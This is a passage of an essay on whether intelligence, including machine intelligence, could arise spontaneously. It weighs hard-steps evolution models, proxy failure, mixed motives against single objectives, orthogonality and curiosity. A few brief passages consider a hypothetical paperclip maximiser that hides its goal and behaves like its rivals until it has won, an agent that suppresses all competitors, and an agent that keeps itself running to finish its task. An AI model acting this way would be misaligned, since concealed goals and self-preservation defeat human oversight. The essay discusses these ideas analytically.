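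The estimate is loose, but it does limit how many hard steps human evolution is likely to have included. With seven hard steps, the chance that all of them fall in the first four-fifths of the period is 0.8⁷, or 21%, and with a hundred steps it is negligible. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This rules out a long run of lucky accidents in recent human evolution, but a single one could make human-level intelligence extremely rare.

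Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate how rarely intelligent life evolves. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei), sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. To assume little about the waiting times, they began by treating each order of magnitude as equally likely, from the time a fast-growing bacterium needs to divide up to 10¹⁰ billion years. Then they updated on the dates of the transitions, correcting for the fact that nobody could have observed a failure. Their probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of completing all four transitions fell from 18% to 0.03%.

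Much of this result comes from the starting assumptions. The dates are strong evidence against very short waiting times, but they are equally compatible with long and extremely long ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how much lower the upper limit on waiting times would have to be to change the result. If no transition could take more than about 16 billion years on average, there would be a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than one-in-ten chance of arising on a planet like Earth. They also accept that SIA would reverse their conclusion.

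They consider such a low limit unreasonable because a transition might need many things to come together at once. If it needs one particular combination of 40 parts, each with two versions, only about one combination in a trillion works. This is like Moravec's argument about devices built in stages, except that the intermediate stages aren't useful. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) suggests this might have happened with the genetic code and symbolic language. A genetic code is useless without machinery to read it, but in living cells the code itself specifies that machinery, so both have to start working at the same time. Prokopenko and colleagues argue that language posed a similar problem. This is a conjecture supported by a game-theoretic model, and it doesn't establish how often either transition would succeed. Evolution in a computer largely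 avoids the first problem because the computer already has an interpreter for its instructions. It would still face the second, unless people supplied the language too.

Even a transition that happened quickly may have been improbable. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* considers a critical step that competes with a faster transition leading to a dead end, such as a genetic code that forms more easily but limits later complexity. On most planets, the dead end would come first and prevent the critical step. The critical step could succeed only where it happened early, so any observers would find that it happened early in their past. The same could be true of nervous systems if a kind that evolves easily but can't support high intelligence usually occupies the niche. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this would not show up in the hard-steps model.

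### Whether there were any hard steps

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there may have been no hard steps. They offer different explanations for the two facts that make Carter's model attractive, but don't claim to have refuted it.

Each of the proposed steps seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that other instances may have left no trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria around 100 million years ago, separately from the much older event that gave plants theirs. Scientists know of only three *Paulinella* species with these structures. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know that the step had happened twice. The first lineage to complete a step may also have taken over the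 niche and kept others from repeating the step.

The second fact is the long delay before humans appeared, for which Carter saw no particular reason. Mills and colleagues think oxygen explains the delay. Judging by the highest permanent human settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history was over. Low oxygen also probably kept eukaryotes from evolving before about 2.2 billion years ago. If intelligence could arise only in the last 9% of the planet's history, its late appearance is not evidence that it was improbable.

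Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose, about 800 million years ago in their model, and that intelligence could not evolve before land vertebrates did. This made short waiting times much more plausible, but left a probability of over 60% that the waiting times were so long that intelligence had less than one chance in a trillion of evolving. That figure again depends on how much probability they initially gave to enormous waiting times, so it doesn't refute Mills and colleagues.

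Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that any single transition might have had to wait for the environment. He objects that this doesn't explain three other facts: the transitions are spaced fairly evenly, the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable is about as long as the gaps between them, and we see no sign of civilisations spreading through space.

The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. Mills and colleagues found that the gaps between the five most popular candidates differ by a factor of only two or three. The hard-steps model predicts gaps that are equal on average, but the gaps in any one history would usually be much less regular than this. The longest of the four gaps would be less than three times the shortest in only about one history in ten. The remaining billion years are a better argument for Hanson, since Mills and colleagues have to accept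 some coincidence between the pace of Earth's chemistry and the ageing of the Sun. As for the empty sky, they point out that astronomers have searched only a small part of it. They expect better telescopes to help settle the matter, because if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets.

For machines, it matters why intelligence is rare as well as how rare it is. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that on some planets oxygen may rise too slowly or not at all, so intelligence could be uncommon for purely geological reasons. Evolution run on a computer would not face that obstacle. Several of the proposed hard steps might not matter either, because a programmer can start with working replicators and let them exchange code. The rare-accident view counts against intelligence arising by itself in machines mainly if the improbable part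 was the evolution of brains or language.

### When intelligence does not pay

Even where selection could produce more intelligence, it may favour something else. Intelligence takes energy and slows maturation, and whether its benefits outweigh these drawbacks depends on how long an animal lives.

Suppose an ordinary animal leaves one offspring per season for as long as it lives. A cleverer variant leaves only 0.8 in each of its first two seasons, because it has to feed a larger brain and is still learning, but 1.3 in every season after that. If 80% of the animals survive from each season to the next, the ordinary kind leaves 5 offspring on average and the clever kind 5.6, so intelligence spreads. If only half survive, the ordinary kind leaves 2 and the clever kind 1.85. Selection then removes the clever kind, because most of them die before the seasons in which they would leave more offspring.

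The drawbacks of intelligence also slow its later evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that when selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement takes longer to spread, which delays any improvement that depends on it. A population can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves, even if a very different design would be much better. So selection may not produce a cleverer animal even if one is possible and would eventually do well.

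Shulman and Bostrom reply that an experimenter can set easier conditions than nature does. Programs don't have to find food, and the experimenter can give them long lives and protect them while they learn. In the example, raising the survival rate from 50% to 80% would be enough to make intelligence an advantage.

This is a good reply for anyone who only wants evolution to produce an intelligent machine, but the result would then be "spontaneous" only in the grade 3 sense, not grade 2. An experimenter who chooses a survival rate because clever agents do better under it is selecting for intelligence, even without scoring any agents.

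Better conditions also help only if there is a path for selection to follow. If language, for example, required a rare combination of changes that were useless separately, long lives and free energy would not be enough to produce it. The experimenter would have to supply the missing combination or run evolution in a very large number of worlds.

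## The case that a varied mix of motives is needed

Even if selection can reach high intelligence, it may get there only through agents with varied motives. This objection comes in three strengths:

- (a) Mixed motives help. A process that produces them reaches high intelligence sooner, or more often, than one that does not.
- (b) Mixed motives are necessary. Without them, selection never gets there.
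- (c) Mixed motives are necessary, and they have to resemble the human mix.

One good example of varied agents outperforming uniform ones would support the claim that mixed motives help. Showing that they are necessary requires ruling out every route without them, and showing that one particular mix is necessary also requires ruling out every other mix. Most published arguments support the first claim, a few come close to establishing the second, and hardly anyone has defended the third.

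### Many programs in one mind

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) argues in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He denies that intelligence is a single substance that some creatures have more of than others. A brain is tiny compared with the world, so evolution kept shortcuts that work very well on one kind of problem and ignore nearly everything else. Hoffman's goose, for example, has a shortcut that works well for eggs but fails with volleyballs.

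Tooby concludes that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that intelligence won't appear just because a computer has enough transistors. It grows when many "idiot savant" programs work together and compensate for each other's weaknesses. This is hard to arrange, because something has to decide when each program helps, translate between their formats and settle their conflicts. For example, Tooby once got stuck halfway up a cliff because his terror of falling conflicted with his need to reach a safe place. He thinks evolution solved these problems because selection tested the programs together, by how well the whole animal behaved.

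Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, had already argued that specialised machinery is necessary to explain what human minds can do, partly because different problems have different standards of success. For example, a woman who chose a mate by her food preferences would choose a very strange one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* places this view at the opposite end of the spectrum from connectionism, which models the mind as a network that learns mostly from experience. *The evolution of domain-general mechanisms in intelligence and learning* takes the middle position that evolution produced both special-purpose devices and general mechanisms that can form useful new associations.

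Even if Tooby is right, a system can have many programs but only one motive. A chess computer could have separate programs for openings, endgames and managing its time, all aimed at winning.

A process with a single objective may also build the variety without help. In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) argue that open-ended intelligence needs a small set of reusable operations, such as retrieving, comparing and checking, plus rules for combining them. The set can be very small, since just five operations in sequences of ten give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, procedures. They cite research that found such operations inside large language models, whose basic training has one objective, predicting the next piece of text. In their account, curiosity and surprise guide exploration in nature, but an artificial agent could treat something as interesting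 whenever it makes new combinations possible. Such an agent would use one measure in place of several motives.

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, come closer to (b), because they argue that evolved motives and evolved concepts depend on each other. For example, an animal can't favour its siblings unless it can tell them from strangers, and telling them apart is useless unless it cares about the difference. This may explain why human minds have both, but a machine might get its concepts another way.

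Tooby himself did not think that intelligence requires desires. He compared the AI systems of 2015 to Buddhas, brilliant teachers who want nothing, and thought it would be insane to give them desires and the power to act on them. On his view, an autonomous machine needs motives because it has to act, but his argument does not establish how many it needs.

### Why evolved animals do not pursue reproduction as a goal

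Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. The animals it produces carry out adaptations, meaning habits and urges that worked for their ancestors, rather than pursuing descendants as their only goal. A hedgehog rolls into a ball in front of a car because rolling up was a good response to predators.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses squirrels to explain why a mix of motives is needed. A squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes could in principle work out that food runs short in winter and that it must survive until spring to mate. But that reasoning takes a brain that understands winter, eating and mating, and squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters before they had such brains. An urge to bury nuts was enough. It is crude, and a few studies suggest that squirrels lose over 70% of the nuts they hide,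 mostly because they forget where they put them. But selection could produce the urge in small steps, and could add other urges for other problems.

This is a fairly good argument for (b) in the early stages of evolution. A simple brain can't plan for a distant goal, and each simple urge solves only one problem, so an animal that must eat, hide and mate needs several. The argument is weaker for programs in an artificial world that don't have to do all of these things. It also doesn't show that an intelligent agent must keep its early motives. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* only predicts that a superintelligence grown by gradient descent would fairly likely pass through a stage with many shallow drives.

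Young animals face a similar problem within their own lives. Suppose one makes 20 choices a day for three years before it can breed, about 22,000 in all, and its only goal is to leave offspring. If it can leave between zero and seven, the final number carries at most three bits of information, because there are eight possible outcomes (2³ = 8). Three bits aren't enough to identify which of the 22,000 choices were mistakes, and they arrive too late for the animal to do better. If hunger provided a yes-or-no signal after every choice, the animal would get up to 22,000 bits, each in time for the next choice.

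Other motives guide a young animal where hunger doesn't. Curiosity makes it investigate things before it knows their use. Play lets it practise chasing and fighting when mistakes do little harm. Attachment keeps it near adults that already know which foods and places are safe.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes a difference in speed that helps explain why evolution would work through such motives. The animals of one generation take many billions of learning steps between them and lose the results when they die, while selection makes one slight change to the balance of traits. Selection can gradually improve what each newborn starts with, including what it finds rewarding, but it can't pass on what the animals learned.

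So a learner that starts with almost no knowledge needs frequent guidance. Several motives could provide it, but so could a teacher, as Turing proposed for his child machine. An agent that already knew a lot could work out which steps lead to its distant goal, and might explore only because it expected the knowledge to be useful. But a world that people leave to itself has no teacher, and its first agents know nothing. The case for varied motives is therefore strongest for grades 1 and 2 of "spontaneous", where nobody selects for intelligence, and much weaker for grade 3.

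### When one measure stops tracking what matters

Hunger is a proxy for reproductive success. An animal that satisfies it usually improves its chances of breeding, but not always. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, describe how proxies tend to fail. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by offering one cent for every rat's tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats were soon running around the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some people had started farming rats for the money.

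When a system rewards or selects by an imperfect measure, it creates pressure that makes the measure a worse guide to the original goal. John and colleagues call this proxy failure. Selection among animals or programs can have this effect without anyone cheating on purpose. But the measure fails only if nothing counteracts the pressure.

For example, suppose an animal divides 12 hours a day between foraging and hiding, and its fitness is the hours spent foraging multiplied by the hours spent hiding. Fitness rises from 3 × 9 = 27 at three hours of foraging to a peak of 6 × 6 = 36 at six, then falls to 27 at nine hours and zero at twelve. An animal motivated only by hunger would forage for all twelve hours. A fear that grew with time in the open could stop it at about six.

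Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, argue that having varied goals is a central defence against proxy failure. Separate circuits in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, drive feeding, drinking and mating. Another region, the striatum, arbitrates between goals. Each goal is an imperfect proxy for fitness, and the goals track fitness better in balance than when one takes over, as in addiction.

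This supports (a) for motives inside one agent. It doesn't establish (b), because an agent whose only goal was to maximize the product of foraging and hiding would also stop at six hours. Mixed motives compensate for imperfect measures, so whether they are necessary depends on whether a better measure is possible. Selection could not easily build a concept of fitness into a squirrel. People may have similar trouble measuring intelligence, which Clune doubted anyone could do well enough to select for it directly.

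Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also apply the idea to populations. They imagine programs that evolve by playing rock-paper-scissors against one another. If they all play rock, a mutant that plays paper will take over, then one that plays scissors, and then rock again. The population cycles without improving. If a third of the programs play each move, no fixed move has an advantage, and a program can get ahead only by doing something new, such as noticing an opponent's habits. Barricelli's number-creatures had also got stuck once they were all of one kind.

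But the rock-paper-scissors players are all trying to win and differ in strategy, so the example is weak evidence on whether a population needs different motives. The same is true of Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' evidence that groups solve problems better when their members first work alone and then combine their solutions. The researchers do recommend building AI systems with different objectives, but as a precaution, and they don't claim that such systems would become more intelligent.

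Kurth-Nelson and colleagues claim only that a diverse and changing pool of agents mitigates proxy failure, although their title uses the word "answer". Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) were similarly cautious in their response to the commentaries, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, where they described several proposals as "viable solutions or at least mitigation strategies".

The evidence from human groups is also less favourable than one might expect. According to the NOMIS Foundation, which supports research, experts have struggled to show that more diverse groups reliably find better solutions. In its summary of a paper by Justin Sulik and colleagues, the foundation suggests this may be because most tests used well-defined problems, such as logic puzzles and pub quizzes, where only knowing the right answer matters. Open-ended evolution isn't a well-defined problem of this kind,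 so variety might help more there, but these studies can't confirm it.

### Teaching, rivalry and cooperation

Another argument for mixed motives is that agents become intelligent partly by dealing with each other. If all of them wanted exactly the same outcome, nobody would have to bargain with, persuade or outwit anyone. When they want different things, each has a reason to work out what the others know and are likely to do.

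Teaching also depends on what agents want. Suppose an adult must give up one meal to teach a lesson that brings the pupil ten extra meals over its life. An adult that cares only about its own meals won't teach unless it expects something in return. But if the pupil is its child and shares half its genes, the benefit counts in selection as about 10 × ½ = 5 meals, more than the one meal given up. Selection will therefore favour an attachment that makes the adult teach even when it expects nothing back.

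However, agents can want different things without having different kinds of motive. Two chess players are rivals because both want to win. Agents that each cared only about their own survival would often conflict, and could trade when one had food and another had shelter. A parent that wanted only descendants would teach its children if it understood why that helped. So the social argument is good evidence for conflicting interests across a population, but weaker evidence for mixed motives in each agent.

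Attachment and loyalty matter more when agents can't calculate the benefits of cooperating. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes Bostrom as saying that members of an intelligent social species might have motives related to cooperation. This doesn't imply that intelligence requires such motives.

### Whether selection weeds out thin goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (lumpenspace, 2026) gives a different argument against single-minded agents. It challenges the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. The standard example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. The essay accepts that such a mind is possible, but argues that where agents compete and improve themselves, an agent with a thin, fixed goal like this is at a disadvantage to agents whose goals lead directly to greater intelligence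 and more options.

The handicap is supposed to have several sources. A paperclip maker has to keep track of what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It has to keep caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of its training, and refuse changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. It must also defend itself against rivals without these burdens.

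Even a small burden would matter in a long enough competition. Suppose a rival doubles its resources every year, while a paperclip maker that starts at the same size loses 1% to its burden and grows by a factor of 1.98. After 100 years the rival is 2.7 times as large, and after 1,000 years it is about 23,000 times as large.

But nobody has measured the burden, and it might be almost nothing. A patient paperclip maker could put off making paperclips and behave like its rivals until it had won. lumpenspace replies that the paperclip maker's motives would still have to hold up under reflection and unexpected events. The essay uses humans as evidence that goals change as intelligence grows, since an urge to explore the next valley turned into mapping the cosmic background radiation. Yet physics students don't usually change their taste in art when they learn quantum mechanics, so a new picture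 of the world can leave many goals unchanged.

If the argument works, it shows that thin-goal minds would lose to others, not that they can't arise. The essay's claim is only that such a system "may lose", which presupposes that it exists. Most of the supposed burdens also fall on agents that can already reflect on their goals and redesign themselves. Early evolving programs can do neither, so the argument doesn't apply to the stages in which intelligence first develops.

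*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* usefully distinguishes the kinds of mind that are possible from the kinds we should expect. The stronger forms of the objection, (b) and (c), are about what selection could produce at all, whereas lumpenspace argues about what will probably win.

The argument also depends on continuing competition. If one agent became powerful enough to suppress all the others, selection between agents would stop, and its goal could be arbitrarily narrow. The essay calls this the real crux and answers that keeping control forever would be a very demanding problem, so the winner would have to stay intelligent. But an agent can stay intelligent without changing its goal.

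The essay is also hard to use as a defence of mixed motives, because the agent it predicts will win values intelligence for its own sake and could be a pure optimiser with intelligence as its one goal. An earlier forum post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, also predicts that the paperclip maker would lose, but to an AI that had become better at simply existing. A commenter on lumpenspace's essay suggested that the winners might not be very intelligent, because huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves quickly, like ants, might outcompete a few clever ones.

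According to the essay, its selection argument would be wrong if agents with narrow targets regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments.

### Whether the mix has to be human

Some people whose arguments support the weaker versions of the objection also give reasons to doubt (c). Tooby thought that evolution had explored only a tiny part of the space of possible programs, and that artificial minds could work on very different principles and think in ways stranger than we can imagine. lumpenspace expects selection to favour intelligence but explicitly denies that human values would come with it.

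The obvious evidence for (c) is that the only species with human-level intelligence has human motives. But this is a single case, and any other intelligent species would also find its intelligence paired with its own motives, whatever they were.

Most octopuses live alone, and the mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, so attachment to a parent is not necessary for an octopus's level of ability. It might still be necessary for human-level intelligence, if language and science depend on years of learning from others. Defending (c) for machines would require showing that no substitute, such as a library of written knowledge, could do for a machine what attachment does for a child.

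## The case that a single objective is enough

If a library can do for a machine what attachment does for a child, other motives may be replaceable too. People who think a single objective is enough go further and expect curiosity, caution and sociability, or at least the matching behaviour, to appear wherever they help an agent get more of the one thing it is trained to get.

### One reward in a rich world

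*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known statement of this view. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes what happens and receives a reward, a single number that measures its progress at that moment. It learns by trial and error to make the total reward as large as possible. Silver and colleagues propose that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward".

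The main example is a squirrel whose only reward is being less hungry. To keep its hunger low in a real wood, it needs perception to tell good nuts from bad, motor skill to collect them, planning to choose where to bury them, and memory to find them again. Other animals may steal the nuts, so it also needs enough social skill to bluff about where they are. The squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for each ability, because it already needs all of them to avoid going hungry.

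Silver and colleagues also think that the choice of reward may not matter much. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. It might first learn to recognise pebbles, then learn how tides move them, use tools to quarry more, persuade people to help, and eventually build a company that collects pebbles. Which abilities it develops depends mostly on its environment, since the same reward in a bare room with a pebble dispenser would only teach it to press a button.

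Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Computer Go researchers had at first treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and had trouble combining the results. AlphaZero got no reward until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned all the parts together, including skills nobody had managed to define well, such as balancing attack and defence. The same method worked for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. So a single objective can remove the difficulty Tooby saw in getting specialised programs to work together, at least in board games.

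The hypothesis may be true but empty. Silver and colleagues accept that a suitably chosen reward could produce any behaviour, so we can always describe an intelligent creature as maximising something. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says that repeated assertion replaces specific evidence. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that maximising reward fails to explain many of the activities on the list, including perception and language.

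Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful learning agents in complex worlds will in practice become generally intelligent, even when nobody chose the reward for that purpose. This conjecture could be false. They don't estimate how much experience the agents would need, and they admit that their examples are far narrower than the natural world.

"Reward Is Enough" also admits that some knowledge has to come before any learning. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. Evolution provides this knowledge in animals, and the paper expects designers to provide it in machines. A machine that arose by itself would have no designers, so selection would have to provide the knowledge, and selection can more easily produce a fear of lions than an understanding of them.

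### Whether one number can carry several aims

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent with conflicting aims needs a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each aim, rather than a single number. Silver and colleagues had suggested that one number could represent several aims as a weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted sum can rule out good compromises.

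For example, suppose an animal can spend the day in one of three places. The meadow offers 10 units of food and no safety, the burrow offers 10 units of safety and no food, and the hedge offers 4 of each. If the reward puts weight *w* on food and 1 − *w* on safety, the places score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. Whatever the weights, either the meadow or the burrow scores at least 5, so the animal never chooses the hedge, even though it is the only place that offers both food and safety.

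This objection holds for weighted sums, but not for single numbers in general. Multiplying food by safety also gives a single number, which is 16 for the hedge and 0 for the other two places.

Vamplew and colleagues add that some preferences don't fit into any single number. For example, an agent with a lexicographic preference for safety over food always takes the safer option and considers food only to break ties. If safety and food vary continuously, no single score ranks all the options correctly. But if the agent can distinguish only whole-number levels of each, with food running from 0 to 99, then 100 × safety + food gives the right ranking. Any real agent has limited senses and memory, so this problem probably doesn't stop a single reward from producing intelligence.

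Changing needs are a more practical problem. An animal that remembers only how rewarding each place was overall won't know where to go when it becomes thirsty, while one that keeps a separate record of water can head for it at once. This is a good reason to keep separate records, but those records don't have to be rewards. Silver and colleagues let their agents learn to predict what they will observe, and an agent that remembers seeing a stream can work out where to drink.

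Vamplew and colleagues make a similar point about language. They think sophisticated speech, such as trying to persuade someone without losing their trust, is more likely to come from several objectives than from one. But a salesperson who cared only about her lifetime sales would also have a reason to keep her customers' trust.

The evidence from biology is more favourable to Vamplew and colleagues. An animal's separate drives work on different timescales, since pain needs a response at once but hunger can wait for hours or days. The appetite for salt alone involves taste receptors, signals from inside the body and detectors in the blood. The brain chemical dopamine seems to signal errors in prediction rather than act as a universal reward, because the brain releases it when things go better than expected. A region at the front of the brain may compare different goods on something like a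 common scale, but their relative values change as the animal gets hungrier or thirstier.

The one known route to human-level intelligence went through animals with several motives, but Vamplew and colleagues describe evolution itself as optimising for one thing, reproductive fitness. They concede that an artificial agent with one external reward might likewise develop its own internal rewards, for example for events that usually come before the external one. They would rather designers built in several rewards from the start, because they consider this more practical and much safer. Those are reasons for engineers to prefer several objectives, but they don't show that a single objective could never produce several motives.

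Silver and colleagues allow an agent's internal reward to differ from its designers' goal, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. If both are right, a single objective may lead to an agent with many motives, as happened in dog breeding, without anyone having to specify the mixture, but that would not support the case for a pure optimiser.

### Which minds are possible

The orthogonality thesis, which lumpenspace challenged, supports the case for a pure optimiser. Bostrom (2012) set it out in *The Superintelligent Will* with the example of a brilliant mind that only wants to count the grains of sand on a particular island. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent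 for long.

*Orthogonality*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a simple argument that a single objective is enough. Someone who must sell titanium cubes to feed her family can work out how to make them efficiently, and she will keep going even if cubes bore her. The same reasoning would work just as well in a mind that had no family and cared only about making cubes.

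If this is right, intelligence doesn't require mixed motives. But the thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones selection would produce. In chess, anyone can place a white pawn on White's first row by hand, but no legal game puts one there. Similarly, it might be possible to build a single-minded genius that could never evolve through a series of ancestors that each had to survive.

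Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be difficult. He also expects intelligent aliens to have motives concerning things like food, injury and offspring, because they evolved. *Orthogonality* notes that any given method of growing AI systems will make some preferences easier to instil than others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) puts the thesis modestly, as the claim that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. That claim undermines the argument that intelligent machines must have human motives, but it gives no reason to expect selection to produce a pure optimiser.

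Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that intelligence and values separate so cleanly in practice. An agent with 20 options at each of ten steps has about ten trillion possible plans, and in an open world the number is vastly larger. The agent needs some way to ignore nearly all of them, and he thinks values do this by marking what is relevant. This is a good argument that an intelligent agent needs something to guide its search, but the guides don't have to be things it wants for their own sake. A chess program ignores most lines of play by estimating which moves are likely to help it win. Heylighen could fairly reply that such estimates are much easier to make in chess because it is a small, orderly world.

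### Exploring because it is useful

A pure optimiser would need to learn about the world without any love of learning, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that it could. He distinguishes three things that people call curiosity: something we value for its own sake, a drive that evolved in us, and behaviours that help to make sense of the world. An effective mind needs the behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and investigating until it has an explanation. It doesn't follow that the mind needs the drive, or that it would value discovery for its own sake.

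He argues the same way about survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee can avoid trucks without fearing death, because it has worked out that it can't fetch the coffee if it is wrecked.

*Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another page that accompanies the book, explains how a mind might decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it finds something out. Suppose that digging up a discoloured patch of ground takes 1 unit of effort, and that one patch in 200 hides something worth 500 units. The expected gain is 2.5 units, so digging is worthwhile. If only one patch in 1,000 hid anything, the expected gain would be 0.5 units, and digging would not be worthwhile. The mind could also set aside time for minor oddities with no obvious use, because it has noticed that they sometimes turn out to be useful.

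Such a mind might learn better than a curious one. Human curiosity evolved before science, so people enjoy useless puzzles and get bored by useful subjects such as the mathematics of lightning. According to the page, even an AI that began with a basic curiosity drive might choose to replace it with a calculation of this kind, although large language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

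But a beginner doesn't know the figure of one patch in 200, so can't do the calculation. A commenter on Soares's post accepts that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asks, "how do you get there?"

Suppose a learner is in a maze with 30 junctions in a row. At each one it can turn left or right, a wrong turn sends it back to the start, and the only reward is at the end. A learner that turns at random will succeed about once in a billion attempts (2³⁰). Until then it gets no reward, so it can't discover that exploring is useful. If it also gets an intrinsic reward for reaching places it has never seen, and it remembers its route, it can master the junctions one at a time, with at most 30 wrong turns in total.

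Sharing experience is an alternative to curiosity. Another commenter on the post points out that kittens have to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into them, whereas robots could share everything that any of them had learned. A million copies of the random learner, pooling their results, would need only about a thousand attempts each. But each extra junction doubles the attempts needed, and with 50 junctions each copy would need about a billion. Pooling results can make up for a lack of curiosity in a fairly simple world, but in a harder one the learner needs earlier signs of progress.

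Soares's argument therefore works best for minds that are already capable. He says he isn't ruling out an AI with something like a human drive. His argument refutes the view that every highly intelligent mind must keep mixed motives, but such motives could still be a stage on the way to high intelligence. That stage is less certain for programs in an artificial world than it was for animals, because a program could pass on what it has learned to its copies instead of making each one start again.

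### Prediction, reward and borrowed variety

The main current evidence that a single objective is enough is that the most capable AI systems came from prediction and reinforcement learning rather than open-ended evolution. Heylighen describes how a large language model first learns to predict human text, and how reinforcement learning from human feedback then strengthens the kinds of answer people prefer. Strictly, these are two objectives, but neither is a list of human drives.

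These systems can now do a good deal of work without help. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts a model will succeed with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs most models about eight times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.

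METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives 50% and 80% time horizons based on over a hundred varied tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data as of October 2026, lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length. If its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long, they are 1 to 1 at 8 hours, 2 to 1 at 4 hours and 4 to 1 at 2 hours, so its 80% horizon is only 2 hours. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5, and they come from software tasks.

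For this question, the bigger limit is that METR chooses the tasks. A long horizon shows that a model can work for a long time towards a goal somebody gave it, but not that it would keep itself going or decide what to do next. Heylighen thinks that today's systems can't choose their own goals in any meaningful sense, because they have no inbuilt need to maintain themselves. Bostrom would answer that an agent can have a reason to keep itself running without any such need, since it may have to be running to finish its task.

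On one reading, these systems show that optimisation can produce high ability without evolved motives. Nobody gave them hunger, play or attachment to a parent, and they were not selected for survival over generations. They also handle a far wider range of problems than AlphaZero, so the evidence now extends beyond board games. If every kind of high ability required a mixture of drives, these systems should not work this well.

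On the other reading, the training objective is simple, but the models got their variety from the training text, which people wrote because they were curious, frightened, competitive, lonely or in love. A lab notebook may exist because its owner wanted to know something, and a letter of complaint because its writer felt cheated. A model that learns to predict such texts gets the results of these motives without having to experience them. Heylighen argues that it also absorbs human values along with the knowledge, which helps it focus on what matters. Feedback from users adds more human preferences.

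Silver and colleagues' account partly supports this reading. They had argued that learning from a fixed collection of data is enough only for problems that the data already largely solve. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. They also doubted that predicting text would be enough to produce the full range of human language. Language models are unclear evidence for their hypothesis because much of the models' ability came from human data rather than from pursuing a reward in a rich world. AlphaZero is clearer evidence because it learned Go without human games, but it learned little besides board games.

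However, even if the borrowed-variety reply is correct, it shows only that mixed motives were needed somewhere in the history of the knowledge a machine uses. A machine can use what curious people discovered without being curious itself, just as a student can use a theorem without sharing its author's ambition. A pure optimiser might therefore still become highly intelligent once that knowledge exists. The reply is strongest against the idea that machine intelligence could arise by itself, because an artificial world starts without that knowledge.

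### An experiment that would separate the readings

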